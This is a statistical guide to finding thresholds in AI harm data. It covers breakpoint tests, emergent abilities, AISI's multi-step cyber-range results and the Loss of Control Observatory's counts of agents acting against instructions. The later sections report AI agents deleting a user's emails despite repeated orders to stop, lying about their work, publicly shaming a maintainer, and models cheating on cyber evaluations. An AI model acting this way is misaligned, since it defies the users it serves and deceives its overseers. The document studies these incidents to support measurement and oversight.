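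If the exposure estimate is too low by the same factor in every quarter, only $a$ changes. If the error changes partway through the record, for example because a company starts counting users differently, that change can look like a threshold.

The model uses the logarithm of the rate, so a steady percentage increase is a straight line and needs no hinge. On the wrong scale, a threshold can appear where none exists. If harm doubles every three quarters for 12 quarters, adding a hinge at quarter 8 to a straight line fitted to the unlogged values removes 93% of the squared error, although the growth rate never changes.

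A Poisson model assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean. Incident counts usually vary more than that, which statisticians call overdispersion. One cause is that incidents arrive in clusters, as when an editor finds a batch of related cases after searching coverage of a single election. There are two common corrections, where $\mu$ is the expected count:

$$\text{quasi-Poisson: } \mathrm{Var}(N) = \phi\mu \qquad \text{negative binomial: } \mathrm{Var}(N) = \mu + \alpha\mu^2$$

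With an expected count of 100 and $\alpha = 0.04$, the negative binomial variance is 500. The count then typically varies by about 22, compared with 10 in a Poisson model. For the quasi-Poisson model, the analyst can estimate $\phi$ from the fitted counts $\hat\mu_t$:

$$\hat\phi = \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_t \frac{(N_t-\hat\mu_t)^2}{\hat\mu_t}$$

Here $n$ is the number of quarters and $p$ the number of estimated parameters. Standard errors are then $\sqrt{\hat\phi}$ times their Poisson values.

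Correcting for overdispersion can reverse a conclusion. *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025) revisits a claim that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases. In a simple quadratic model of 354 records, the coefficient on the squared term was about -88. Its standard error was 29 under a Poisson model, which made the bend look convincing. The standard error rose to 95 under a quasi-Poisson model and 101 under a negative binomial model, which put the estimate less than one standard error from zero. The Poisson and quasi-Poisson standard errors imply a variance about 11 times the mean.

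The fall also appeared in a better model, which allowed for differences between industries and replaced the quadratic with a hinge whose corner was slightly rounded. All 4,000 simulated estimates of the slope beyond the hinge were negative. A quadratic can therefore give the right answer, but here the evidence came from the more flexible model. The analyst had to choose how much to round the corner because the data were too limited to determine it, and a quarterly series on AI harm would have the same limitation.

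### Why ordinary p-values are too small

An ordinary p-value for a change in slope is valid only if the analyst chose the breakpoint before seeing the data. If the analyst tries every position and keeps the best, a large result is more likely to arise by chance. Muggeo reports that the usual tests then detect a false threshold three to five times as often as they should, so a nominal 5% error rate becomes 15% to 25%.

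If no threshold exists, $c$ is zero and $\tau$ has no effect on the data, so $\tau$ has no true value to estimate. Andrews (1993) explains in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* that this gives the test statistics a nonstandard distribution.

An analyst who knows the threshold's position from information outside the data can still use an ordinary test. In June 2023, for example, OpenAI updated ChatGPT in a way that made it harder to jailbreak. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) compares the later decline in jailbreak prompts with a projection of the earlier rise. Because the date of the update was on record, a test for a break in that month needs no correction for searching over possible dates, though other events that month could still explain any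 break.

For an unknown position, the statistician Robert Davies derived an upper limit on the p-value. The analyst calculates a test statistic $S_k$ for the change in slope at each of several candidate breakpoints. With $M$ as the largest statistic and $V$ as the total of the changes, up or down, between neighboring ones,

$$p \lesssim \Phi(-M) + \frac{V e^{-M^2/2}}{\sqrt{8\pi}}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The first term is the ordinary one-sided p-value, and the second corrects for searching across candidates. If the statistic rises from 0.3 to 2.3 across the candidates and then falls to 1.3, $M$ is 2.3 and $V$ is 3. The ordinary p-value is then 0.011, but the corrected p-value is 0.053. Muggeo says five to ten candidates are usually enough. The original formula requires the amount of noise to be known. *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present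 only under the alternative* (Davies, 2002) extends the theory to linear models where the amount of noise has to be estimated.

Andrews instead raised the limit that the largest statistic must exceed, and later published a corrected table of these limits (Andrews, 2003). For a change in one coefficient at the 5% level, the limit is 3.79 if the analyst tests only the midpoint of the record, 6.40 for a search of the middle fifth, 8.68 for the middle 70%, and 9.71 for the middle 90%.

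These limits assume a long record and a predictor whose behavior does not change over time. Frontier capability keeps rising, so it violates the second assumption. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen 2012), a lecture on economic forecasting, gives an example where this matters. Hansen tested for a break in a model of US economic growth, using quarterly data since 1960. The p-value was 0.008 under Andrews's theory, but 0.106 when he simulated the test's behavior with the actual predictors.

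Hansen (2015), in *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*, adapts this kind of simulation to a broken line:

1. Fit a straight line to the real data and keep the residuals.
2. Multiply each residual by a random number from a standard normal distribution. This gives an artificial harm series with no threshold.
3. Keep the capability series as it is, search the artificial series for its best breakpoint, and record how much the kink improves the fit.
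4. Repeat thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial series that improve at least as much as the real one.

The method corrects for searching because it repeats the search on every artificial series. Hansen applied it to 218 years of US data to see whether growth slows when government debt passes some share of national income. The best-fitting threshold was 43.8%, and the test statistic was 5.66. The p-value was 0.15 after allowing for the search, but would have been about 0.02 if he had fixed that threshold in advance.

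Hansen calls this result inconclusive, not evidence against a threshold. In his simulations, the test detected a change in slope as large as his estimate only about 70% of the time. An analyst with 15 quarters of AI data would usually have much less power to detect a threshold, unless the change were very large compared with the noise.

### How precisely the data locate a breakpoint

A good estimate of the slope above a threshold needs several points there. If $m$ evenly spaced points lie above it and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, a separate line through them has a slope with a standard error of

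$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{12}{m(m^2-1)}}$$

With $\sigma = 3$, the standard error of the slope is 2.1 for three points and 0.7 for six. If the last three quarters of the invented record contained that much noise, the estimated slope of 6 would be very uncertain.

The position of the breakpoint is uncertain too. Hansen recommends trying each candidate position and keeping all those that fit nearly as well as the best one. In a large sample, a 90% interval includes every breakpoint whose sum of squared residuals is within $2.7\sigma^2$ of the minimum. For the invented record with $\sigma = 3$, the interval is roughly 8.2 to 10.7. If the breakpoint is at the upper end, only two quarters lie beyond it.

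The usual confidence interval, an estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, is unreliable for a threshold. In Hansen's simulations, 90% intervals of this kind contained the true threshold only 67% to 75% of the time. Intervals from his recommended method, with limits from a simulation, contained it 87% to 91% of the time. For the real debt data, that method gave an interval of 31% to 70%. The highest threshold he searched was also 70%, so a wider search might have extended the interval.

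Different methods can also give very different intervals for the date of the same break. Hansen's lecture dates a drop in the volatility of US growth to the third quarter of 1983 (1983:3). One method gave a 90% interval from 1983:2 to 1983:4, while another gave an interval from 1980:4 to 1993:4. An analyst who wants to attribute a break to a particular model release should therefore report the interval and check what else happened within it.

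A recent threshold is the hardest to test. Hansen recommends leaving the first and last 15% of a record out of the search, because estimates near the ends can be misleading. In a 12-quarter record, that excludes breaks after about quarter 10. He also describes another test by Andrews, designed for the end of a record. It compares the model's errors in the latest observations with its errors in earlier runs of the same length. With nine earlier quarters and three recent ones, there are only seven earlier runs to compare, so even if the recent errors are larger than those in all seven, the evidence is limited.

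### Autocorrelation and unrelated trends

These tests become less reliable when the noise is autocorrelated, meaning that an unusually high quarter tends to be followed by another. For estimating an average, $n$ observations whose correlation with the previous observation is $\rho$ are worth about

$$n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. Fifteen quarters with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about five. Errors that drift slowly can also look like a bend.

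A steadily changing predictor does not cause this problem by itself. In one check, Hansen kept the debt series at its historical values and simulated growth rates with no threshold. His test found a threshold in 10.6% of cases, close to the intended 10%. The simulated errors were independent, and his model included the previous year's growth to account for dependence between years. Including the previous quarter's harm is a sensible first step for AI data, but it adds another parameter to estimate from a short record.

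The Durbin-Watson statistic gives a quick check of the residuals $e_t$:

$$d = \frac{\sum_t (e_t-e_{t-1})^2}{\sum_t e_t^2}$$

The Durbin–Watson statistic $d$ is near 2 for independent errors and near 0 for errors that change slowly. For a straight line fitted to the invented record, $d$ is 0.50. It is low here because the line lacks the kink, but slowly drifting errors could give the same value. A low $d$ therefore shows that the model is inadequate, but not why.

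A near-zero correlation can hide a threshold, but a strong correlation can also arise between unrelated quantities that both change slowly, as with Yule's marriages and death rates. In 1974, the econometricians Clive Granger and Paul Newbold generated pairs of independent random walks and regressed one on the other. The relationship was significant by the usual test in about three-quarters of the pairs. They called these results spurious regressions and warned researchers to be suspicious whenever $R^2$, the share of variance explained, is larger than $d$.

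From 2023 to 2025, yearly AI incident counts have a correlation of 0.98 with the best score on Epoch's index at the end of each year, and 0.99 with the calendar year. Any quantity that rose fairly steadily over those years, including the number of users, would correlate about as well. These data therefore cannot separate the effect of capability from that of time.

Adding the date to the regression helps only if capability sometimes rises faster or slower than its trend. Researchers can also compare harms that should have different thresholds. If better voice cloning causes fraud, voice fraud should increase after voice systems improve, while text-only fraud should not change at that point. A general increase in reporting would probably affect both.

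### Comparing curves by their forecasts

An analyst can compare several curves by their out-of-sample error instead of testing for one threshold. In its April 2026 study of AI progress, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to four capability measures. The curves included a straight line, a broken line, a quadratic, an exponential, and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The study is about capability over time, not harm, but its method would also be useful for relating capability to harm.

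Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on later data, then added one observation and repeated this. Before comparing the curves, the researchers chose errors over the next six months as their main measure. They also prepared each dataset in four ways, such as using only record-setting models or only major releases, and checked whether dropping observations changed which curve predicted best.

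The three measures that showed acceleration were the Epoch index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and an index of mathematics tests. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models forecast best overall, but for any single measure several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The fourth measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

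The broken line in this comparison had a breakpoint only if the data justified one under the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. This score penalises extra parameters. For least-squares models,

$$\text{BIC} = n\log(\text{SSE}/n) + k\log n$$

where SSE is the sum of squared residuals, $k$ is the number of parameters, and lower scores are better. A kink adds two parameters, its position and its change in slope. With 15 quarters, it has to reduce the squared error by about 30% to improve the score. A smooth exponential can pass that test when the only alternative is a straight line, so the comparison should include smooth curves as well.

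Forecast comparisons detect a threshold late, because a model cannot estimate a bend that has not yet happened. For the invented record, forecasts one quarter ahead would have been:

| Quarter | Actual harm | Straight line | Quadratic | Broken line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 11 | 12 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 8 or more |
| 12 | 18 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 18.0 |

All three models fail to predict the rise in quarter 10. Once that quarter is included in the data, many broken lines fit exactly, and their forecasts for quarter 11 range from 8 upward with no limit. The broken-line model needs a second point beyond the threshold to give a definite forecast, and would need more if the data were noisy.

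### A hinge in the incident counts

In January 2026, participants in an AI forecasting hackathon fitted a Poisson model to incidents from the 1990s to 2025 in the AI Incident Database. They added a hinge at 2021, which allowed the growth rate to change that year. They projected that recorded incidents would increase 6- to 11-fold by 2030.

Over five years, that range corresponds to growth of about 43% to 62% a year. The database's published counts have recently grown about 55% a year, which would produce about a ninefold increase over five more years. The forecast is therefore close to a continuation of recent growth.

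The forecasters added the hinge because they had noticed the counts rising markedly from around 2021. An ordinary test of the change in slope would therefore be invalid, just as it would be after a formal search. The date also has an obvious explanation unrelated to capability. The AI Incident Database launched publicly in November 2020. Editors could record later incidents as they happened but had to find earlier ones in old coverage, which would make the count grow faster from 2021 even if harm did not. ChatGPT's release cannot explain the change because it came almost two years after the hinge.

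The model's horizontal axis is time, not capability, and the model does not divide incidents by exposure, so the hinge provides almost no evidence of a capability threshold. The hinge may still be useful for forecasting, because it lets the model give less weight to growth from before the database existed.

The forecasters tested the method by training it on earlier years and comparing its predictions for 2022 to 2024 with the recorded counts. It did much better than a simple baseline in 2024, when incidents surged, but did not beat it every year. The baseline carried forward an average of recent years, so almost any growing curve would beat it in a year of strong growth. A fairer test of the hinge would compare the model with the same Poisson model without the hinge.

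The backtests have two other weaknesses. The forecasters chose 2021 as the hinge using later data, which gives the model an unfair advantage, because someone making a forecast at the end of 2021 would have had only one year of data after the hinge and could hardly have known where to put it. They also used the backtest errors to set the width of their uncertainty ranges, so those errors can't be used as an independent test of whether the ranges are reliable. The forecasters describe the result as a forecast of recorded incidents, not of all harm from AI, and note that the model assumes growth will continue without leveling off.

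Such trends can change quickly. Cebrian and colleagues forecast cases from OECD monitor data for January 2018 to October 2024, during which incidents and hazards rose from about 20 a month to more than 500, with a peak of 844. Their method, exponential smoothing, gives more weight to recent observations and has no hinge. It produced three scenarios for 2030: more than 2,500 cases a month, about 1,000, or a decline below the level at the time. In January 2026, the monitor's six-month average was 326. If the monitor counted cases the same way throughout, the count had fallen well below its late-2023 level.

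## Whether a sharp rise is real or made by the measure

A breakpoint test can show that the trend in harm bends upward by more than chance would produce, but not why. Steady improvement in AI systems can produce a sharp rise if causing harm requires many steps to go right, or if AI lifts more and more people past the skill level an attack needs. The rise can look even sharper if a test records only complete success or gives each model only a few attempts.

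### How steady improvement produces a steep rise

The earlier example of a 20-step attack extends to any number of steps. If an attack has 32 independent steps, and each succeeds with probability $p$, the whole attack succeeds with probability $p^{32}$. If a run ends at the first failed step, the chance of completing at least $k$ steps is $p^k$, so the average number of steps completed is

$$p + p^2 + \dots + p^{32} = \frac{p(1-p^{32})}{1-p}$$

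| Success per step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing the attack | Chance of at least one completion in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 8.7 | 3% | 29% |
| 0.95 | 15.3 | 19% | 88% |
| 0.98 | 23.3 | 52% | over 99% |
| 0.99 | 27.2 | 72% | over 99% |

The average number of steps more than doubles between 0.80 and 0.90, but an analyst who recorded only completed attacks would see almost no change. The completion rate then climbs from 3% to 52% between 0.90 and 0.98.

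The completion rate rises from 10% to 90% as the failure rate per step falls from 6.9% to 0.33%, about a 21-fold improvement. If developers halved the failure rate every six months, this rise would take about 26 months. It would look sudden only to someone who tested models rarely or plotted the completion rate on a capability scale that compressed those months.

### The 32-step simulated attack

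The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives results for runs of up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished in 10 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of 10, the first model to finish at all. A later version of the same model finished 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

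If all 32 steps were equally hard, an average of 16 completed steps would imply a success rate of about 0.953 per step and a completion rate of about 22%. At that rate, Opus 4.6 would finish about 2 of 10 attempts on average, but it would finish none about 9% of the time. The small number of attempts could therefore explain why it finished none.

Another model with a similar average makes that explanation less convincing. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts the average for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at 17 steps. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 finished one of 10 attempts.

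| Model | Average steps | Completions expected in 10 attempts if steps are equally hard | Actual completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 4.6 | 3 |

The three models finished four runs, but the calculation predicts about nine. Their 26 failed runs also went further than predicted, averaging about 16 completed steps instead of about 12. If all steps were equally hard, early failures would be more common than late ones, because a run has to reach a step before it can fail there. The difference of about four steps is a little over twice its standard error, which is moderate evidence that later steps were harder or that runs ran out of tokens partway.

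A single hard step would fit the figures well. Suppose a model passes step 17 of 32 10% of the time and each of the other steps 99% of the time. It completes 16 steps on average but finishes all 32 only 7% of the time. If a better model passes step 17 half the time and the other steps no more often, the average rises to 21 steps and the completion rate to 37%. That is close to the change from Opus 4.6 to the first Mythos Preview. These probabilities are invented, but they show that one improved skill could account for most of the rise.

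AISI's data do not establish why runs stop. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The token limit also affects how far runs get. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that three of the five models it examined on this network were still gaining steps at the limit of 100 million tokens.

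The steps are also unlikely to be independent. *CyScenarioBench*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, notes that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence or recover from their own errors. Multiplying success rates from isolated tasks would then overestimate the completion rate. Differences between runs can cause an underestimate instead, because a model that starts with a good plan may succeed at every step. An average of 16 steps could mean a completion rate anywhere from 0%, if every run stops at step 16, to 50%, if half the runs finish and the rest fail at the first step.

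Ten attempts also leave the completion rates very uncertain. For 3 completions in 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 65%. If Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview had the same true rate and produced three completions between them, all three would come from Mythos Preview about one time in 10. The news site The Decoder reported AISI's first result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as 2 of 10, and AISI later reported 3 of 10. The rise from 0 completions for Opus 4.6 to 6 for the later Mythos Preview is much harder to attribute to chance, so the evidence for improvement is good. But the data cannot show whether the completion rate jumped in April or had been climbing for months from a level too low to detect in 10 attempts.

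### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about this problem in general tests of language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that extrapolating the performance of smaller models could not, alone, predict such abilities.

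In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attributed many of these jumps to the way researchers scored the tests. If a model has to get every token of an answer right, its score is roughly $p^n$, where $p$ is the probability of getting each token right and $n$ is the number of tokens. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) adds that the jump looks more abrupt when the curve has only a few points. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still explains the dispute this way, noting that exact-match scores jump while the probabilities that models assign to the correct tokens improve smoothly.

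Later work has weakened the claim that a better metric removes every jump. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) says that Schaeffer and his colleagues made the improvement continuous for only some of the original abilities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes their result more directly and lists tasks where it still finds jumps, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation.

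A smooth score can also improve when the ability does not, as *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) shows with the Brier score. This score adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. Suppose a test has four options per question, and each option is correct equally often. A model that always puts 100% on option A scores 1.5 on average. A model that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75, even though it is no better at answering the questions.

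The paper instead compares models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. It finds that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a certain level, even when measured with continuous metrics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary, at the same point in training. That result describes changes during the training of small models, so it is weak evidence about differences between successive commercial releases.

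Another view is that the gains are real but can be explained. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes researchers who attribute the gains to a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and in-context learning, a model's ability to use examples in its prompt. If in-context learning improves predictably, researchers may be able to forecast abilities that depend on it.

Some sharp rises come from the metric, but others remain when the metric is changed. Scoring the same runs with more than one metric is the only way to tell which kind a given rise is.

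### When the harm itself is all-or-nothing

For AI harm, the main reply to Schaeffer and his colleagues is that completing an attack is all-or-nothing. An examiner can give partial credit for a partly correct answer, but an attacker who fails at step 31 does not take over the network. If only completed attacks cause harm, the completion rate is the right measure, and the steep rise in harm is real even though the underlying skill improved smoothly.

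The reply is weaker where unfinished attacks do damage. An intruder who steals passwords at step 10 and gets no further has already harmed someone. An analyst who counted only full takeovers would see a sharper rise than the actual rise in harm.

The number of attempts also matters, because attackers can try repeatedly. In a thousand independent attempts on the 32-step attack, the expected number of successes is 0.8 when each step succeeds 80% of the time, 34 at 90%, and 194 at 95%. Harm can therefore begin well before a model succeeds in a test with 10 attempts.

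Defenders can delay the rise in completed attacks. If each step of a 32-step attack succeeds 99% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 72% of the time. If each step also has a 2% chance of alerting someone who stops the attack, that rate falls to 38%. AISI's 32-step network had no active defenders, so its results overestimate how often the same models would succeed against a well-defended company.

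### A jump from no successes to every attempt

In December 2026, AISI published results on a harder simulated network called Zero Energy, which has modern defences and no planted route for an attacker. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated technical fault cut short its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol completed none.

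Smooth improvement could produce this result only if it were very fast. If a task has many equally hard steps, its completion rate is about $e^{-nf}$, where $n$ is the number of steps and $f$ is the failure rate per step. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts. A true completion rate of 22% would give no successes in 12 attempts about 5% of the time, and a true rate of 76% would give 11 out of 11 about 5% of the time. Even a rise from 22% to 76% requires $f$ to fall more than fivefold, whatever the value of $n$, and OpenAI released all three models between July and November.

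A limit on time or computing power could also explain a sharp rise. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models succeeded on every attempt, but the newer one was nearly three times as fast. If GPT-5.6 Sol was slower still, it may have been making progress when its attempts ended. AISI said it might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different set-up.

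Two other findings suggest the gain was not just an effect of scoring. AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier networks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a sharp increase on a separate benchmark, where the model found and exploited previously unknown software flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. These results are good evidence of a large improvement in a short time, but much weaker evidence of a true threshold, because no model had an intermediate score.

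The test conditions also affected where the jump appeared. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's statement that a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The models' safeguards were off, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. Without the error, the first success might have come from a later model. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Tests that go from too hard to too easy within one generation of models will keep producing such jumps.

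### More people past a skill bar

Harm can also rise sharply because AI helps more people reach the skill that an attack requires. Suppose skill follows a normal distribution, the bar is 4 standard deviations above average, and AI raises everyone's effective skill by $d$ standard deviations. The share of people who can do the harm is then the part of the normal curve beyond $4-d$:

$$1-\Phi(4-d)$$

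| Help from AI, in standard deviations | People able, per million | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | |
| 1 | 1,350 | 43-fold |
| 2 | 22,750 | 17-fold |
| 3 | 158,655 | 7-fold |
| 4 | 500,000 | 3-fold |

As help grows steadily, the first standard deviation of it multiplies the number of capable people by about 43, and the second by about 17. Each person becomes capable at a particular level of help, but that level varies between people, so the total has no threshold. A logarithmic axis would show that proportional growth is fastest at the start, when the numbers are still tiny.

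These multipliers depend heavily on the shape of the distribution's upper tail, which nobody has measured for skill at causing harm. The logistic distribution looks much like the normal one near the middle but has more people at the extremes. With the same standard deviation and bar, it puts about 700 people per million above the bar before any help, and the first standard deviation of help multiplies that number by only about 6.

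The evidence that the mechanism exists is better than the evidence for its size. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* says that Anthropic's Claude Code can write and run attack scripts on demand, and that people without technical skills find it hard to install, though this barrier is falling rapidly. AISI grades its cyber tasks by the experience they require, and expert tasks require more than 10 years. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of attempts. But these tests measure what a model does alone. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, so nobody can convert the models' scores into standard deviations of help.

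This calculation would not fit a model that carries out a whole attack by itself, because such a model would bring everyone who can run it past the bar at once. The number of capable people would jump when the model became widely available without effective safeguards. AISI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed models on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months. An analyst could look for either effect in police or court records. If AI is lowering the bar, a growing share of attackers should have little previous experience.

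### Checks on a sharp rise

Partial-credit scores are the most direct check on whether a sharp rise is real. In their assessment of Kimi K3, AISI and its American counterpart used two measures to score models' attempts to exploit software flaws. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 earned 32.2% of the available credit and the leading US models 76.2%. On the strictest measure, Kimi K3 took full control of the target system in none of the 41 tasks, and the leading models did so in 20. Kimi K3 therefore looks incapable on the all-or-nothing score, even though it earned a little under half as much partial credit as the leaders.

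A score should give credit only for progress towards the harm, because a smooth score can reward something else, as the Brier example shows. Recording the step at which each run stopped also helps. If many runs stop at the same step, the model may lack a single skill, which a later model could acquire suddenly. If runs stop at many different steps, improvement is more likely to be gradual, and a forecast based on the success rate per step is more likely to hold.

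Using several metrics is safer than using one, but an analyst has to check whether any of them contains a hidden cutoff. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as "unlocked" if a model solves it in at least two of five attempts. If a model's true success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, the chance that the task counts as unlocked rises from 8% to 81%. They separately measured reliability, the share of attempts that succeed on unlocked tasks, and it also improved across model generations on most of their benchmarks.

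They also recommend reporting results at a range of computing budgets. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. If scores jump at one budget but rise gradually at a larger one, the smaller budget probably produced the jump.

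Running more attempts per model shows the low end of the curve. A model with a 22% completion rate needs 13 attempts to have a 95% chance of finishing at least once, but a model with a 3% rate needs 99. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs about $85 for Opus 4.6, so 99 attempts would cost about $8,400. Models that nearly always fail early or nearly always finish need fewer attempts, so spreading attempts evenly is wasteful. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues a test while the result is uncertain and stops it once the estimate is precise enough.

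Finally, someone has to read the successful runs to check whether the models cheated. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a newer model finds a way to get the answer without carrying out the attack, completions can jump even though its ability to attack a real network has not changed.

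## A worked case: reports of AI agents acting against instructions

The Loss of Control Observatory tracks cases in which AI systems act against their users' wishes in ordinary use. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from AISI. Its data are better suited to searching for a threshold than the yearly incident counts because they are daily and span several model releases. Reported incidents rose almost fivefold between October 2025 and March 2026. They then fell to about half that level by June and nearly doubled in July, although the best AI systems kept improving throughout.

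### What the Observatory counts

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and the first five months of data, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. It defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the user or developer wants. Clear evidence of either half of that definition is enough for an incident to count, so the data can include agents that openly ignore an order and agents that lie about their work. In one case, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages while the user kept telling it to stop. In another, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and published a blog post shaming the volunteer who rejected it.

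The researchers found these cases in four steps:

1. They searched X for posts that mentioned AI, included a word for misbehavior or an expression of alarm, and had an image or a link to a shared chat. This gave 3,391,950 posts.
2. A fast, cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant and kept the doubtful ones, which left 183,420.
3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. A score of 5 means that the post has clear evidence, such as a screenshot, and that an ordinary error is a less likely explanation than scheming or something related to it. Outside experiments, 895 posts scored 5 or more.
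4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

The last step matters because a single story can account for many posts. The deleted emails account for 112 of the 895. But the merging rule can combine separate events if they involve the same product and the same action within 60 days, which becomes more likely as incidents become more common. The researchers checked every group of three or more posts and split one group into six unrelated deletions by Claude. They also split five posts about Replit, a coding tool, into five incidents, although they describe two of the five as later reports of events already on the list.

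The dates also show when the posts were made, not when the events happened. One of the Replit posts, from October 2025, seems to be about a deleted database that made the news in July. Mistakes like these probably affect few of the 698 incidents, but they could distort week-to-week comparisons.

Most of the incidents did little or no lasting harm. The more serious ones include a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business and the deletion of a system that held two and a half years of student work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that poor understanding of instructions could explain these cases just as well as scheming. The total may therefore combine mistakes that better models would make less often with deception that they might attempt more often, much like the failures and misuse in the invented record. Claude also rated the harm in each post, so the researchers could plot the serious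 cases separately.

### How reliable the scores are

Two experts scored 52 posts by the same rules, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.70 between them. The researchers then ran nine language models three times each on the same posts. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to the experts' agreed scores, with a kappa of 0.77, and gave the most consistent scores across runs.

Claude's figure does not mean that it judged the posts better than an expert would. The agreed score was usually the average of two opinions, and averaging cancels some of each person's error. If kappa behaves like a correlation, a third expert as reliable as the first two should score about

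$$\frac{0.70}{\sqrt{(1+0.70)/2}} = 0.76$$

against their average, so Claude did about as well as one more expert. The researchers also chose it as the best of nine models on these 52 posts, which makes 0.77 slightly optimistic.

A check on 52 posts cannot measure the error that matters most here, which is Claude wrongly giving a post a score of 5 or more. Only about one screened post in 200 scored that high. If Claude made this error on one in every thousand screened posts, it would produce 183 of the 895 credible reports, and a test on 52 posts would almost certainly miss it. However, these errors would probably hide growth instead of creating it, because they would rise only in line with the number of screened posts, from about 31 in the first month to 53 in the last. If each one had become a separate incident, the genuine incidents would have risen nearly eightfold, from 34 to 266.

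The cutoff is a bigger concern because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, so a small change in the quality of posts could change the count a lot. For example, if users began attaching fuller screenshots, posts that would have scored 4 would score 5, even if the agents behaved the same. Plotting only the 182 incidents that scored 6 or more would show whether the rise depends on the cutoff.

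### How much reports rose

The researchers compared the first 32 days of the record with the last 32, and used two other counts from X as baselines:

| Series | 12 Oct to 12 Nov 2025 | 9 Feb to 12 Mar 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
| Reports that passed the first screen | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |

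Chance is not a plausible explanation for the rise in incidents. The average rose from 2.0 to 10.0 a day, and the *t*-statistic for the difference was 10.3. That test treats each day as independent, although one popular story can prompt similar posts for days. If the correlation between neighboring days were 0.5, the 32 days in each period would be equivalent to about 11 independent days, and the statistic would fall to about 6, still far too large for chance.

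The two baselines help rule out the explanations that people posted more about AI or complained about it more, because negative posts would then have grown about as fast as incidents. They do not account for growth in the use of agents, which is the relevant exposure for most of these incidents. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers using AI at work posted most of the cases recorded in 2026.

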